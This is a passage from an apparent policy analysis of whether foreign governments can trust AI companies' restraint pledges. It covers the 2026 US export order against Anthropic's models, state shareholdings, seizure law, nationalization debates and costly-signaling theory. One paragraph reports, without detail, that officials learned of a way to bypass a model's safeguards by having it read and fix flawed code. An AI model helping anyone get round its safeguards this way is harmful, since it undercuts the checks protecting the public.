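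Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone that night rather than try to sort customers by nationality. It had refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February, as it was free to do, but a licence requirement is a legal prohibition, and willfully violating American export controls can bring up to twenty years in prison.

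Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology with military uses. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

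It is unsettled whether the law applies to a chatbot. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the provider may not have "exported" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt and receives text, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic would also have found this order harder to challenge than the supply-chain-risk designation, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court. The company could still have raised constitutional objections.

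Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a more specific explanation. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same.

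Amazon researchers reported the bypass, as Anthropic confirmed in a statement carried by MLex (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own models. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny to Congress that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order kept foreign spies from getting anything they could not get elsewhere.

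On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list included major American firms and government agencies, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 began returning to customers the next day. Mythos 5 went back to American organizations first, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government on widening access to other partners, including foreign ones.

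The government gained some influence over later releases. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). After the controls ended, he posted that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Paubox, *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

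### What the order meant abroad

The sudden loss of the models created uncertainty among American allies and set back their cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Digital Applied (2026), a guide for business customers, mentions a "sovereignty backlash in Europe", although a vendor's guide is weak evidence of what ministers thought. European governments still had grounds for concern. Microsoft had promised them in 2025 that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but a company with 90 minutes to comply would have to switch off the service before suing.

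The order threatened outsiders' ability to check promises of restraint, although it did not make Anthropic break one, since a company can hardly misuse a model it withholds. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Its British staff were foreign persons, so on a literal reading of the order they would have needed a licence to test the model again. A foreign government that relies on its own testers can therefore lose access through an order unrelated to the pledge.

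The order was an act of the state itself, and it shows that Washington thought these models could be useful to military intelligence and was willing to deny them even to allies at short notice. It shows little about whether the United States would threaten anyone, because restrained and aggressive governments both want to keep useful tools from foreign spies.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering became available on 26 October 2026. In it, the company described the June restrictions and warned that similar actions could happen again and could significantly harm its reputation whatever their outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report. The company also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory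 action", as quoted in Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

American companies can owe investors damages if a prospectus misstates or omits something important, so a foreign analyst has more reason to believe the facts in this document than those in a blog post. The warnings are less informative, because a company risks a lawsuit if it omits a danger that later materializes but risks almost nothing by listing one that never does. The prospectus confirms that Anthropic's lawyers took a repeat seriously enough to mention, but it does not help much in estimating *c*.

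### American government shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government agreed to acquire 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. It received no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got an option to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories.

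These rights would not let officials overrule a company's pledge, but the government could put pressure on Intel without owning shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to China. Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder might harm its business abroad, which brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024. The company evidently expected some foreign governments to treat even a passive stake as a sign of state control.

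The government obtained much stronger rights over US Steel in June 2025, when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It received a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but gives the president a veto over moving US Steel's headquarters, shifting production abroad or closing certain plants. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, reportedly after Lutnick told the company that the administration would use the golden share to block the plan.

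A golden share in an AI company could give the state a veto over model releases or the terms of military contracts. The company would keep its name, staff and published policies, so a foreign reader might not notice that the state could now block a decision to honour those policies. Lutnick said in August 2025 that the administration was discussing stakes in defense contractors, and he described Lockheed Martin as practically an arm of the government because nearly all its revenue came from the government. Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, so that argument would not justify a stake in Anthropic.

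### Golden shares in China

China has used special shareholdings mainly to supervise online media. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary for about 2 million yuan. The stake let the company appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose an official with a background in internet regulation. In 2020, state investors had bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media platform, and also received a board seat. In early 2023, the press reported that a state fund had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

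According to press reports, the ByteDance director has a say in business strategy, investment plans, senior appointments and content control. ByteDance says the arrangement concerns its Chinese services and gives the state no influence over its business abroad. That may be true of the director's formal powers, but the subsidiary holds important licences, and the director can tell other officials about plans they would not otherwise have known about. The stake therefore probably raises *c* more than it lowers *r*, which intelligence and security laws had already brought close to zero.

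State money has also reached Chinese AI developers through ordinary investment. In March 2025 Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, raised more than a billion yuan from investors including state funds in Hangzhou. Soon afterwards it raised money from state-backed investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu. Such investors do not necessarily hold vetoes. They may be investing for local jobs and tax revenue, and a city government has no obvious interest in military AI. A foreign government should ask what rights come with a state's shares, since a 1% stake with a board seat can give more control than a 10% stake without one.

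A golden share also slightly changes what a pledge reveals about the state. If a state-appointed director could have blocked the pledge and did not, the state at least tolerated it. But the state gives up little by tolerating a pledge that the same director can help reverse later.

### Seizure under American law

The main legal limit on a presidential takeover dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills.

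Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He considered presidential power strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

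When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act still allowed presidents to requisition property, but his lawyers considered the procedure too slow. That power expired in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize an AI company today would have less statutory authority than Truman did. The Communications Act lets a president take over communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war, but no court has decided whether this covers an AI company's data centres.

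*Youngstown* restrains the president acting alone but does not protect a company from Congress. Congress authorized military force three days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, so a rival should not expect it to take long in a crisis. The ruling also came eight weeks after the government seized the steel mills. The government could return a mill intact, but officials who had run an AI company for eight weeks could keep a copy of its weights. Even if a court ordered them to delete the copy, a foreign government could not confirm that they had.

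If the seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires "just compensation". Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government could pay much less than the company is worth. Taking all of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each would cost $200 million, but taking 51% would cost $102 million and still bring control. Anthropic has separated control from ownership further. One special share lets a trust appoint most of the board, and another gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Neither share carries a claim on the company's economic value.

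Porcaro suggests that a government could seize just those two shares and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell its stock. He admits that courts might be sceptical of such a novel approach and that a seizure may be unlikely soon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the prospectus. Porcaro thinks the prospectus may omit the risk that a government could seize control cheaply.

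His argument is a problem for anyone who trusts Anthropic's pledges because of the company's structure. The company's trust exists partly to keep investors from pushing it off its mission, which is a reason to raise *s*. But the structure also concentrates control in two shares, which may make the company easier for the state to take over.

### An American takeover: the railways

The United States has taken over a whole industry before. In December 1917, eight months after entering the First World War, President Wilson took control of the railways under a law Congress had passed in 1916. The owners kept their property and received rent based on their earlier earnings, while a federal agency set fares and decided which freight moved first. Congress returned the lines to their owners in March 1920.

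The takeover also overrode the railways' earlier obligations. North Dakota had fixed the rates they could charge within the state, but in 1919 the Supreme Court held that federal rates replaced them. If a wartime takeover could displace rates set by law, a company's voluntary promise would hardly survive one. The railways later returned to private control, however, so a takeover might suspend a pledge rather than end it.

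### The debate over nationalizing AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI. He thought the government would not let a start-up control a technology that could decide a war, and that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors, or a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers, so the government would not need to formally seize the companies. It is too early to judge the forecast.

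In *Soft Nationalization*, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued the same year that the state was more likely to take control gradually. They expected it to combine measures such as security requirements, export controls and government shareholdings as its concerns grew. The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. The government excluded Anthropic from defense work, shut off its newest models and then obtained a commitment to cooperate on releases. But it withdrew the export controls after 18 days, which suggests that state control can also shrink.

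Other writers want the state to take over AI companies. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalization was the only way to control the technology. On this view, competing companies will always be tempted to cut corners on safety, while a public body could slow down without losing customers. But a government in an arms race also has reasons to hurry, and nationalizing the American companies would not remove the competition with China.

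The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes such control. In 2023, its analyst Adam Thierer criticized proposals to move the most advanced AI work into government-run facilities, arguing that they would be unworkable without very intrusive enforcement. The institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a similar objection to the June order, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track a crate of chips by serial number, but not a stream of text. This is a good objection to rules that leave many private users with access, but it has less force against a full takeover, in which the state would hold the weights itself.

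Opponents of nationalization also fear giving one administration control of such a powerful technology. This should matter to a foreign government, because a company that can refuse unlawful or reckless requests is one of the few checks on how an aggressive leader uses the technology. If the state owned the company, only the state's own courts, legislators and officials could restrain that leader.

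### What is left of an earlier pledge

Suppose that an American company had promised never to let its models control weapons without human approval. As the state's involvement grew, the promise would fare as follows:

| State action | Who decides how the models are used | Who is still bound by the promise | Where a foreign government can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | The company, within the terms of its licence | The company | The company |
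| Passive shareholding | The company's board | The company | The company, or the state as a shareholder |
| Golden share | The board, unless the state uses its veto | The company, where the state lets it | The company, while the state can deny responsibility |
| Seizure of the controlling shares | A board that the state appoints | The company, until the new board withdraws the promise | The state |
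| Seizure of the models and data centres | The state | Nobody who controls the models | The state, which made no promise |

The last two rows differ more in law than in practice. If the government seizes the shares, the company survives with its contracts and published policies, and customers who lose money might sue. If it seizes the models instead, the company still has its promise but no models to apply it to.

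A golden share, which gives the state a veto, may be the hardest case for an outsider to judge. The state can leave the veto unused for years while the company keeps its word and earns a good reputation, then use it in the week of a crisis. After an open seizure, everyone knows that the people who made the promise are no longer in charge.

### Could a takeover make a treaty easier?

Nationalization might have one advantage for a foreign state. A company cannot sign a treaty or stop its government from buying from a competitor. If the American government owned all the leading developers, a rival state could negotiate with the one party able to commit them. The government could admit inspectors to its data centres and order every laboratory to obey the same limit. The risk of compulsion by the home state would drop out of the earlier formula, leaving only the state's own sincerity in doubt.

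A state can bind itself in ways that a company cannot. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had taken on a legal obligation by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A US president who had taken over the AI companies could make a similar declaration about their models, and other states could hold the United States to it.

A state can commit companies it does not own. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to apply its prohibitions to everyone on their territory, and international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. An AI treaty could work the same way, with national laws that bind the companies. Nationalization would make such a treaty easier to enforce at home, but the main obstacle is getting governments to want one.

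The early nuclear age shows how little state ownership achieves without that willingness. In 1946, the American government controlled the country's entire nuclear weapons programme and proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected to the inspections and to letting the United States keep its bombs until controls were in place. The two countries did not agree on a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963.

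A rival might also take the seizure itself as preparation for war. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.4 that the United States is restrained, and thinks a takeover half as likely under a restrained government (0.25) as under an aggressive one (0.5). After the takeover its belief falls to

(0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

An offer to negotiate would then have to be twice as likely from a restrained government as from an aggressive one just to bring the belief back to 0.4. The government might also classify the test results that the companies used to publish, leaving the rival with less information when it was most alarmed. A takeover would therefore be more likely to reassure a rival if the two states had already agreed on limits and inspections.

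## What makes a company pledge costly enough to believe

A company that still controls its own models can try to make a pledge believable by putting something valuable at risk. Economists and political scientists have studied this method since the 1970s, first in hiring and later in international crises. A foreign government can use their theory to work out what such a pledge reveals about the company and, in one special case, about its home state.

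### From job applicants to states

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a diploma can help an employer even if the course taught the applicant nothing. In a simple version of his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive worker 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Each year of study costs the unproductive worker 1 and the productive worker only 0.5, because productive people find studying easier.

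Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has studied for 1.5 years and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. An unproductive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse. Only productive workers study, so the employer is right to trust the diploma. Any requirement between one and two years has this effect. If the employer asks for less than one year, everyone studies, and if it asks for more than two, nobody does.

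The diploma is informative because it is harder for unproductive workers to earn. If studying were equally hard for everyone, an expensive degree would show only that the applicant wanted the job.

The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to international crises in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He says a state sinks costs when it takes on costs it cannot recover, whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it makes a later retreat more damaging to itself, as when a president publicly promises to defend an ally and will look weak if he abandons it. Moving troops to a border does some of both, because the state spends money and improves its chances in a war. Fearon was writing about threats, so the costs he describes help show that a state will fight. For a pledge of restraint, the sender needs to face a penalty for breaking it.

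### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the size of that cost depends on what the sender does later. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these two differences allow four combinations and named the two that Fearon had left out.

Installment costs are fixed costs the sender will pay later. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for one base. Reducible costs are costs the sender pays now but can partly recover by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters, for instance, recovers some of their value only if it fights.

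In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET applied all four to AI:

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test its models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Keeping account of how it uses AI chips in its data centres |
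| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Some of these examples are weaker than they look. A company can stop paying an installment cost, and Quek notes that the sender may also need to tie its hands to convince others that it will keep paying. The investment in interpretable models is only loosely a reducible cost, because a company that planned to break its promises would also benefit from understanding its products better.

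CSET also studied how companies signal through the timing of a release. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, giving up early revenue and attention. The delay lasted only until a competitor released its own chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off the race that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

### A bond of $2 billion

A company could tie its hands with money as well as with its reputation, by promising to forfeit a fixed sum, or bond, if it broke its pledge. Let *F* be that sum and *B* the benefit of being believed. Let *q* be the chance that the company breaks the pledge, with one value for a sincere company and a higher one for an insincere company. The pledge separates the two when

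*q*(sincere) × *F* < *B* < *q*(insincere) × *F*.

In an invented example, a company forfeits $2 billion if it breaks its pledge and gains $1 billion if others believe it. A sincere company expects a 10% chance of breaking the pledge, so its expected cost is 0.1 × $2 billion = $0.2 billion. That is less than the $1 billion gain, so it pledges. An insincere company expects a 90% chance, which raises the expected cost to $1.8 billion, so it does not pledge. The sincere company still faces some risk because it can break the pledge by accident. Nolan reports, for example, that Anthropic warned investors it might lose sight of parts of its own operations as Claude does more of the work.

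Now suppose both companies also expect a 50% chance, *c*(1 − *r*) in the formula from the beginning of the report, that the home state will compel them to break the pledge and that they will be unable to resist. The sincere company's chance of breaking the pledge rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Its expected cost rises to $1.1 billion, which is more than the benefit, so it stops pledging even though it is as sincere as before.

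With a legal-compulsion exception added, a company pays nothing if its government ordered the breach. The sincere company's expected cost falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $0.1 billion, so it pledges again. But the insincere company's expected cost also falls, to 0.5 × 0.9 × $2 billion = $0.9 billion, so it pledges too.

| Terms of the bond | Sincere company's expected cost | Insincere company's expected cost | Who pledges |
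|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of compulsion | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion | Only the sincere company |
| 50% chance of compulsion, bond still payable | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion | Neither |
| 50% chance of compulsion, with an exception | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion | Both |

A bond that the company must pay even under compulsion therefore reveals what the company expects of its own government. In this example, a sincere company posts the bond only if it thinks the chance of irresistible compulsion is below about 44%. If the bond were $5 billion, the threshold would be about 11%. An exception for compulsion removes this information. When compulsion is likely, the exception can also hide insincerity, because the insincere company expects a government order to excuse it half the time and might even ask for one.

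The company could instead offer a smaller bond. If the bond is $1.5 billion and the chance of compulsion is 50%, the sincere company expects to lose $0.825 billion and the insincere one $1.425 billion, so only the sincere one pledges. But a bond of this size shows only that the company puts the chance of irresistible compulsion below about 63%. A foreign government that mainly wants to know whether the company is honest could accept the smaller bond, but a government that worries about the home state should ask for a larger bond.

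Even a large bond does not directly measure the state's intentions. A company may think its government is unlikely to compel it successfully because the government probably won't try, or because it trusts the courts to block an order. If the state is certain to try and the company expects to resist successfully 80% of the time, the chance of successful compulsion is 20%. The chance is also 20% if the state has a 20% chance of trying and the company cannot resist. A rival would find the state that is certain to try much more alarming. The company may also be wrong about its government.

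### Who would hold the money

No frontier AI company has publicly posted such a bond, and one would be hard to set up and enforce. An American court might excuse the company from paying, since Section 707 of the Defense Production Act already shields companies that break contracts to fill priority orders. The money would have to be held by someone outside the home state's reach, and the home state might forbid the company from sending it there.

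The state could also repay the company for the lost bond. A government that badly wanted a capability might regard $2 billion as a small addition to the price, and a company that expected repayment would not be deterred by the bond. A foreign government would at least learn that the state was spending its own money to break the pledge, but only if it saw the payment.

Someone would also have to decide whether the company had broken its word. Anthropic could not see how the American military used Claude, so neither it nor a foreign judge could have said with confidence whether the military had crossed the company's two lines. A bond is therefore poorly suited to promises about classified work, though it suits promises that outsiders can see being broken, such as publishing test results before each release.

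Patell and Guest suggest a similar arrangement for states, in which the United States would put assets in escrow and get them back if it kept a commitment to restraint. They consider such reducible costs among the more promising signals but admit that escrow is well outside ordinary policy. Escrow would also make the state, whose intentions are in doubt, bear the cost, whereas a company's bond does so only if the state has to reimburse the company.

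Without a bond, companies mostly stake their reputations on their pledges. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that an AI developer's statements of ethical commitment can signal its intentions only if they reliably accompany ethical conduct. The value of a reputation for keeping promises could tie a company's conduct to its statements if customers leave companies that break their promises.

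Researchers disagree about how large such losses usually are. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), which studies threats between states, calls them audience costs. It cites several studies that find evidence of these costs, but says there is less evidence that they are usually large enough to bind a government. When the costs are too small, a state may still find it worthwhile to bluff.

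How much a broken pledge damages a company's reputation also depends on the audience. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. A company's American customers might be just as forgiving in a crisis, and some would praise it for helping the army. Its foreign customers might leave, but the home state could already have cut them off. In a crisis, the damage may therefore be close to zero.

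### Do costly signals persuade people?

Costly signaling theory assumes that receivers work out what a signal would have cost an insincere sender. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this for sunk costs in three controlled experiments. Senders randomly assigned strong reasons to stand firm were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers gave way less often than the senders expected. A company that turns down a large contract may therefore overestimate how much this convinces others.

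Politicians responded more as the theory predicts. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented a hypothetical crisis to 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs made the politicians see a state as more resolved, and the Israeli public reacted in the same direction. How much the politicians believed a signal depended on their general views on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

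*Quick on the Draw*, an experimental study of how Americans read other states' intentions, notes that most such experiments test hostile signals and few test reassurance. An exception is *The Price of Peace* (2020), in which Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals pushed opinions further apart, because the people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most.

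This is discouraging for a company that hopes to calm a rival government. The officials it most needs to convince probably already see it as an arm of its state, and they may dismiss a costly pledge as a trick. However, the survey participants were ordinary citizens, while a defence ministry employs analysts who can study what a company gave up. Those analysts may judge this more accurately and still share their minister's suspicions.

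The size of the cost also matters. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments comparing free, cheap and expensive signals. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, only expensive signals were more credible than free ones, but with reducible costs, even cheap signals were more credible. A company that spends a little on a safety project may therefore gain no credibility abroad, unless keeping its promise is the only way to recover the money.

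People can also trust a promise too much because it took effort to make. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) compared promises that took senders different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say that more laborious promises were more reliable, so they may have been responding to the effort without considering whether it was evidence of reliability. A foreign reader could likewise trust a company's safety framework too much because it is 100 pages long.

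### When the prize outgrows the cost

Patell and Guest identify two problems with using costly signals to show restraint in advanced AI, which they call power shift and type shift.

The power-shift problem is that a state's future gains from powerful AI could far exceed any cost it bears today. Suppose, in another invented example, that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to both a restrained state and an aggressive one, and that the aggressive state would gain another 100 by exploiting its lead later. The restrained state will accept a cost of at most 10 for a signal that prevents the attack, while the aggressive state will accept up to 110. No sunk cost can deter the aggressive state without also deterring the restrained one. This is the reverse of Spence's example, in which the better worker found the signal more worthwhile.

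Patell and Guest conclude that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to making a promise believable, because a state pays them whether or not it later exploits its advantage. A cost that depends on later conduct could work in principle. An aggressive state would gain nothing from exploiting its lead if doing so cost it more than 100. But it is hard to find a penalty that large for a state that has outgrown its rivals. Other states usually punish a broken promise by withholding future cooperation, which a dominant state might no longer need.

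Companies have a smaller version of the same problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. At that rate, $2 billion is about eleven days' revenue, and after another quarter of 45% growth it would be less than eight. A bond would have to grow with the company, for instance by being set as a share of revenue.

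The amount a company can forfeit is also limited. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A company could not post a bond as large as the harm either, so the penalty for the worst breaches would always be too small.

The type-shift problem is the later turn to aggression discussed at the beginning of the report. Even the same leaders may want more once they have more power. Patell and Guest add that rivals may assume the worst about leaders who hold an unprecedented advantage, because nobody has seen how they behave with one. Regular diplomacy can help a little, since each contact gives the rival fresh evidence about what the state wants.

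These objections are strongest if a rival is certain that the United States will achieve overwhelming superiority. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less sure, and may expect to catch up. A commitment would then need to last only until they did, and modest costs might be enough to make it believable.

### How companies kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most systematic record of whether companies keep their promises. They scored the seven original signatories of the 2023 commitments and nine later ones on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text of the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt promised.

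The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had less time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

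These scores measure how much companies have shown the public, which may be less than they have done. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards against spies among its staff. Some zeros are less serious than they look, because several signatories do little model development and had few weights to protect. But a foreign government has little more information than the public, so an undocumented safeguard gives it almost no reason to believe a pledge.

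The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed what a company did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, for example after six months, on which actions they took because of the commitment. They also criticize the White House for creating no way to monitor the promises. In the terms used above, the companies tied their hands only loosely, because nobody was responsible for detecting breaches and breaches carried no penalty.

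### Promises Anthropic dropped and added in 2026

Anthropic dropped a promise in 2026, the same year it defended the two military limits. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 omitted that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

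Anthropic made this change on the day Hegseth gave it his ultimatum over military use, but there is no public evidence that the government asked for it. Competition is enough to explain the change. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals who carry on, and those rivals may build the dangerous model anyway. Rosenstock describes the general problem that some signals require no change in behaviour, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with commercial success.

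The change should lower a foreign government's estimate of *s*, but mainly for promises that would slow the company down. Anthropic announced the change openly, which is better than breaking the old promise in secret, but a rival can't plan much around a promise that a company can withdraw at any time. States often deal with this by agreeing on a notice period. The United States, for example, had to give six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A company could likewise promise to give several months' warning before weakening a pledge, although its government might order it to waive the delay.

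Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

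The commitment to embedded evaluators is an installment cost, since Anthropic has to keep admitting outsiders and answering their questions. It could also strengthen the company's other promises, because an evaluator inside the company is more likely to notice a breach than someone reading its website. How much it reassures a rival depends on who the evaluators are and what they may publish. American evaluators with security clearances might see more than others but be unable to tell a foreign government what they saw. They would also see little of what the military does with a model after delivery.

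A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others agree. It is still more believable than a promise to pause alone, because the company could keep it without falling behind. A foreign government might reasonably give more weight to it than to the stricter promise that Anthropic abandoned.

### Who can change Anthropic's mind

Changes of ownership and leadership are Anthropic's version of the type-shift problem, and the company has tried to protect its mission from them. Like the 2023 policy, its structure mainly protects against commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance investors' interests with a wider public purpose.

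A separate company, Founder LLC, owns the share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes most of the board, is meant to have five independent trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security.

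Founders who care only about their own power would also want a majority of the votes, so holding one does little to distinguish sincere founders from ambitious ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's recent public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. Giving a trust control of the board is a more informative signal, because ambitious founders would be reluctant to do it. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, and that the trust resembles a good general governance body more than one devoted to AI safety.

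Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace most of the board in a single year. Even if the trust's share passed to someone with no interest in the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

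The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. This reduces what they would personally gain by breaking a promise for profit. Investors accept some of the cost too, since Anthropic warned them that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of their shares.

However, this structure gives nobody outside Anthropic the right to enforce a pledge, and it did not stop the company from dropping its promise to pause. It also offers almost no protection against a government order, which binds the company no matter who elects its directors.

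Anthropic's mission also favors some states over others. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI for mass surveillance, and said it was committed to working with free societies to counter this. An ally might find that reassuring, but a Chinese official could read it as a promise to help the other side. He would take that promise more seriously if the founders had firmer control of the company.

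### What the Pentagon refusal cost

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two military limits is the most prominent case of an AI company accepting a loss to keep a pledge. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, so the direct loss was small. Based on revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that share is at most $168 million a quarter. The Pentagon's 2025 award was capped at $200 million, little more than one day's revenue.

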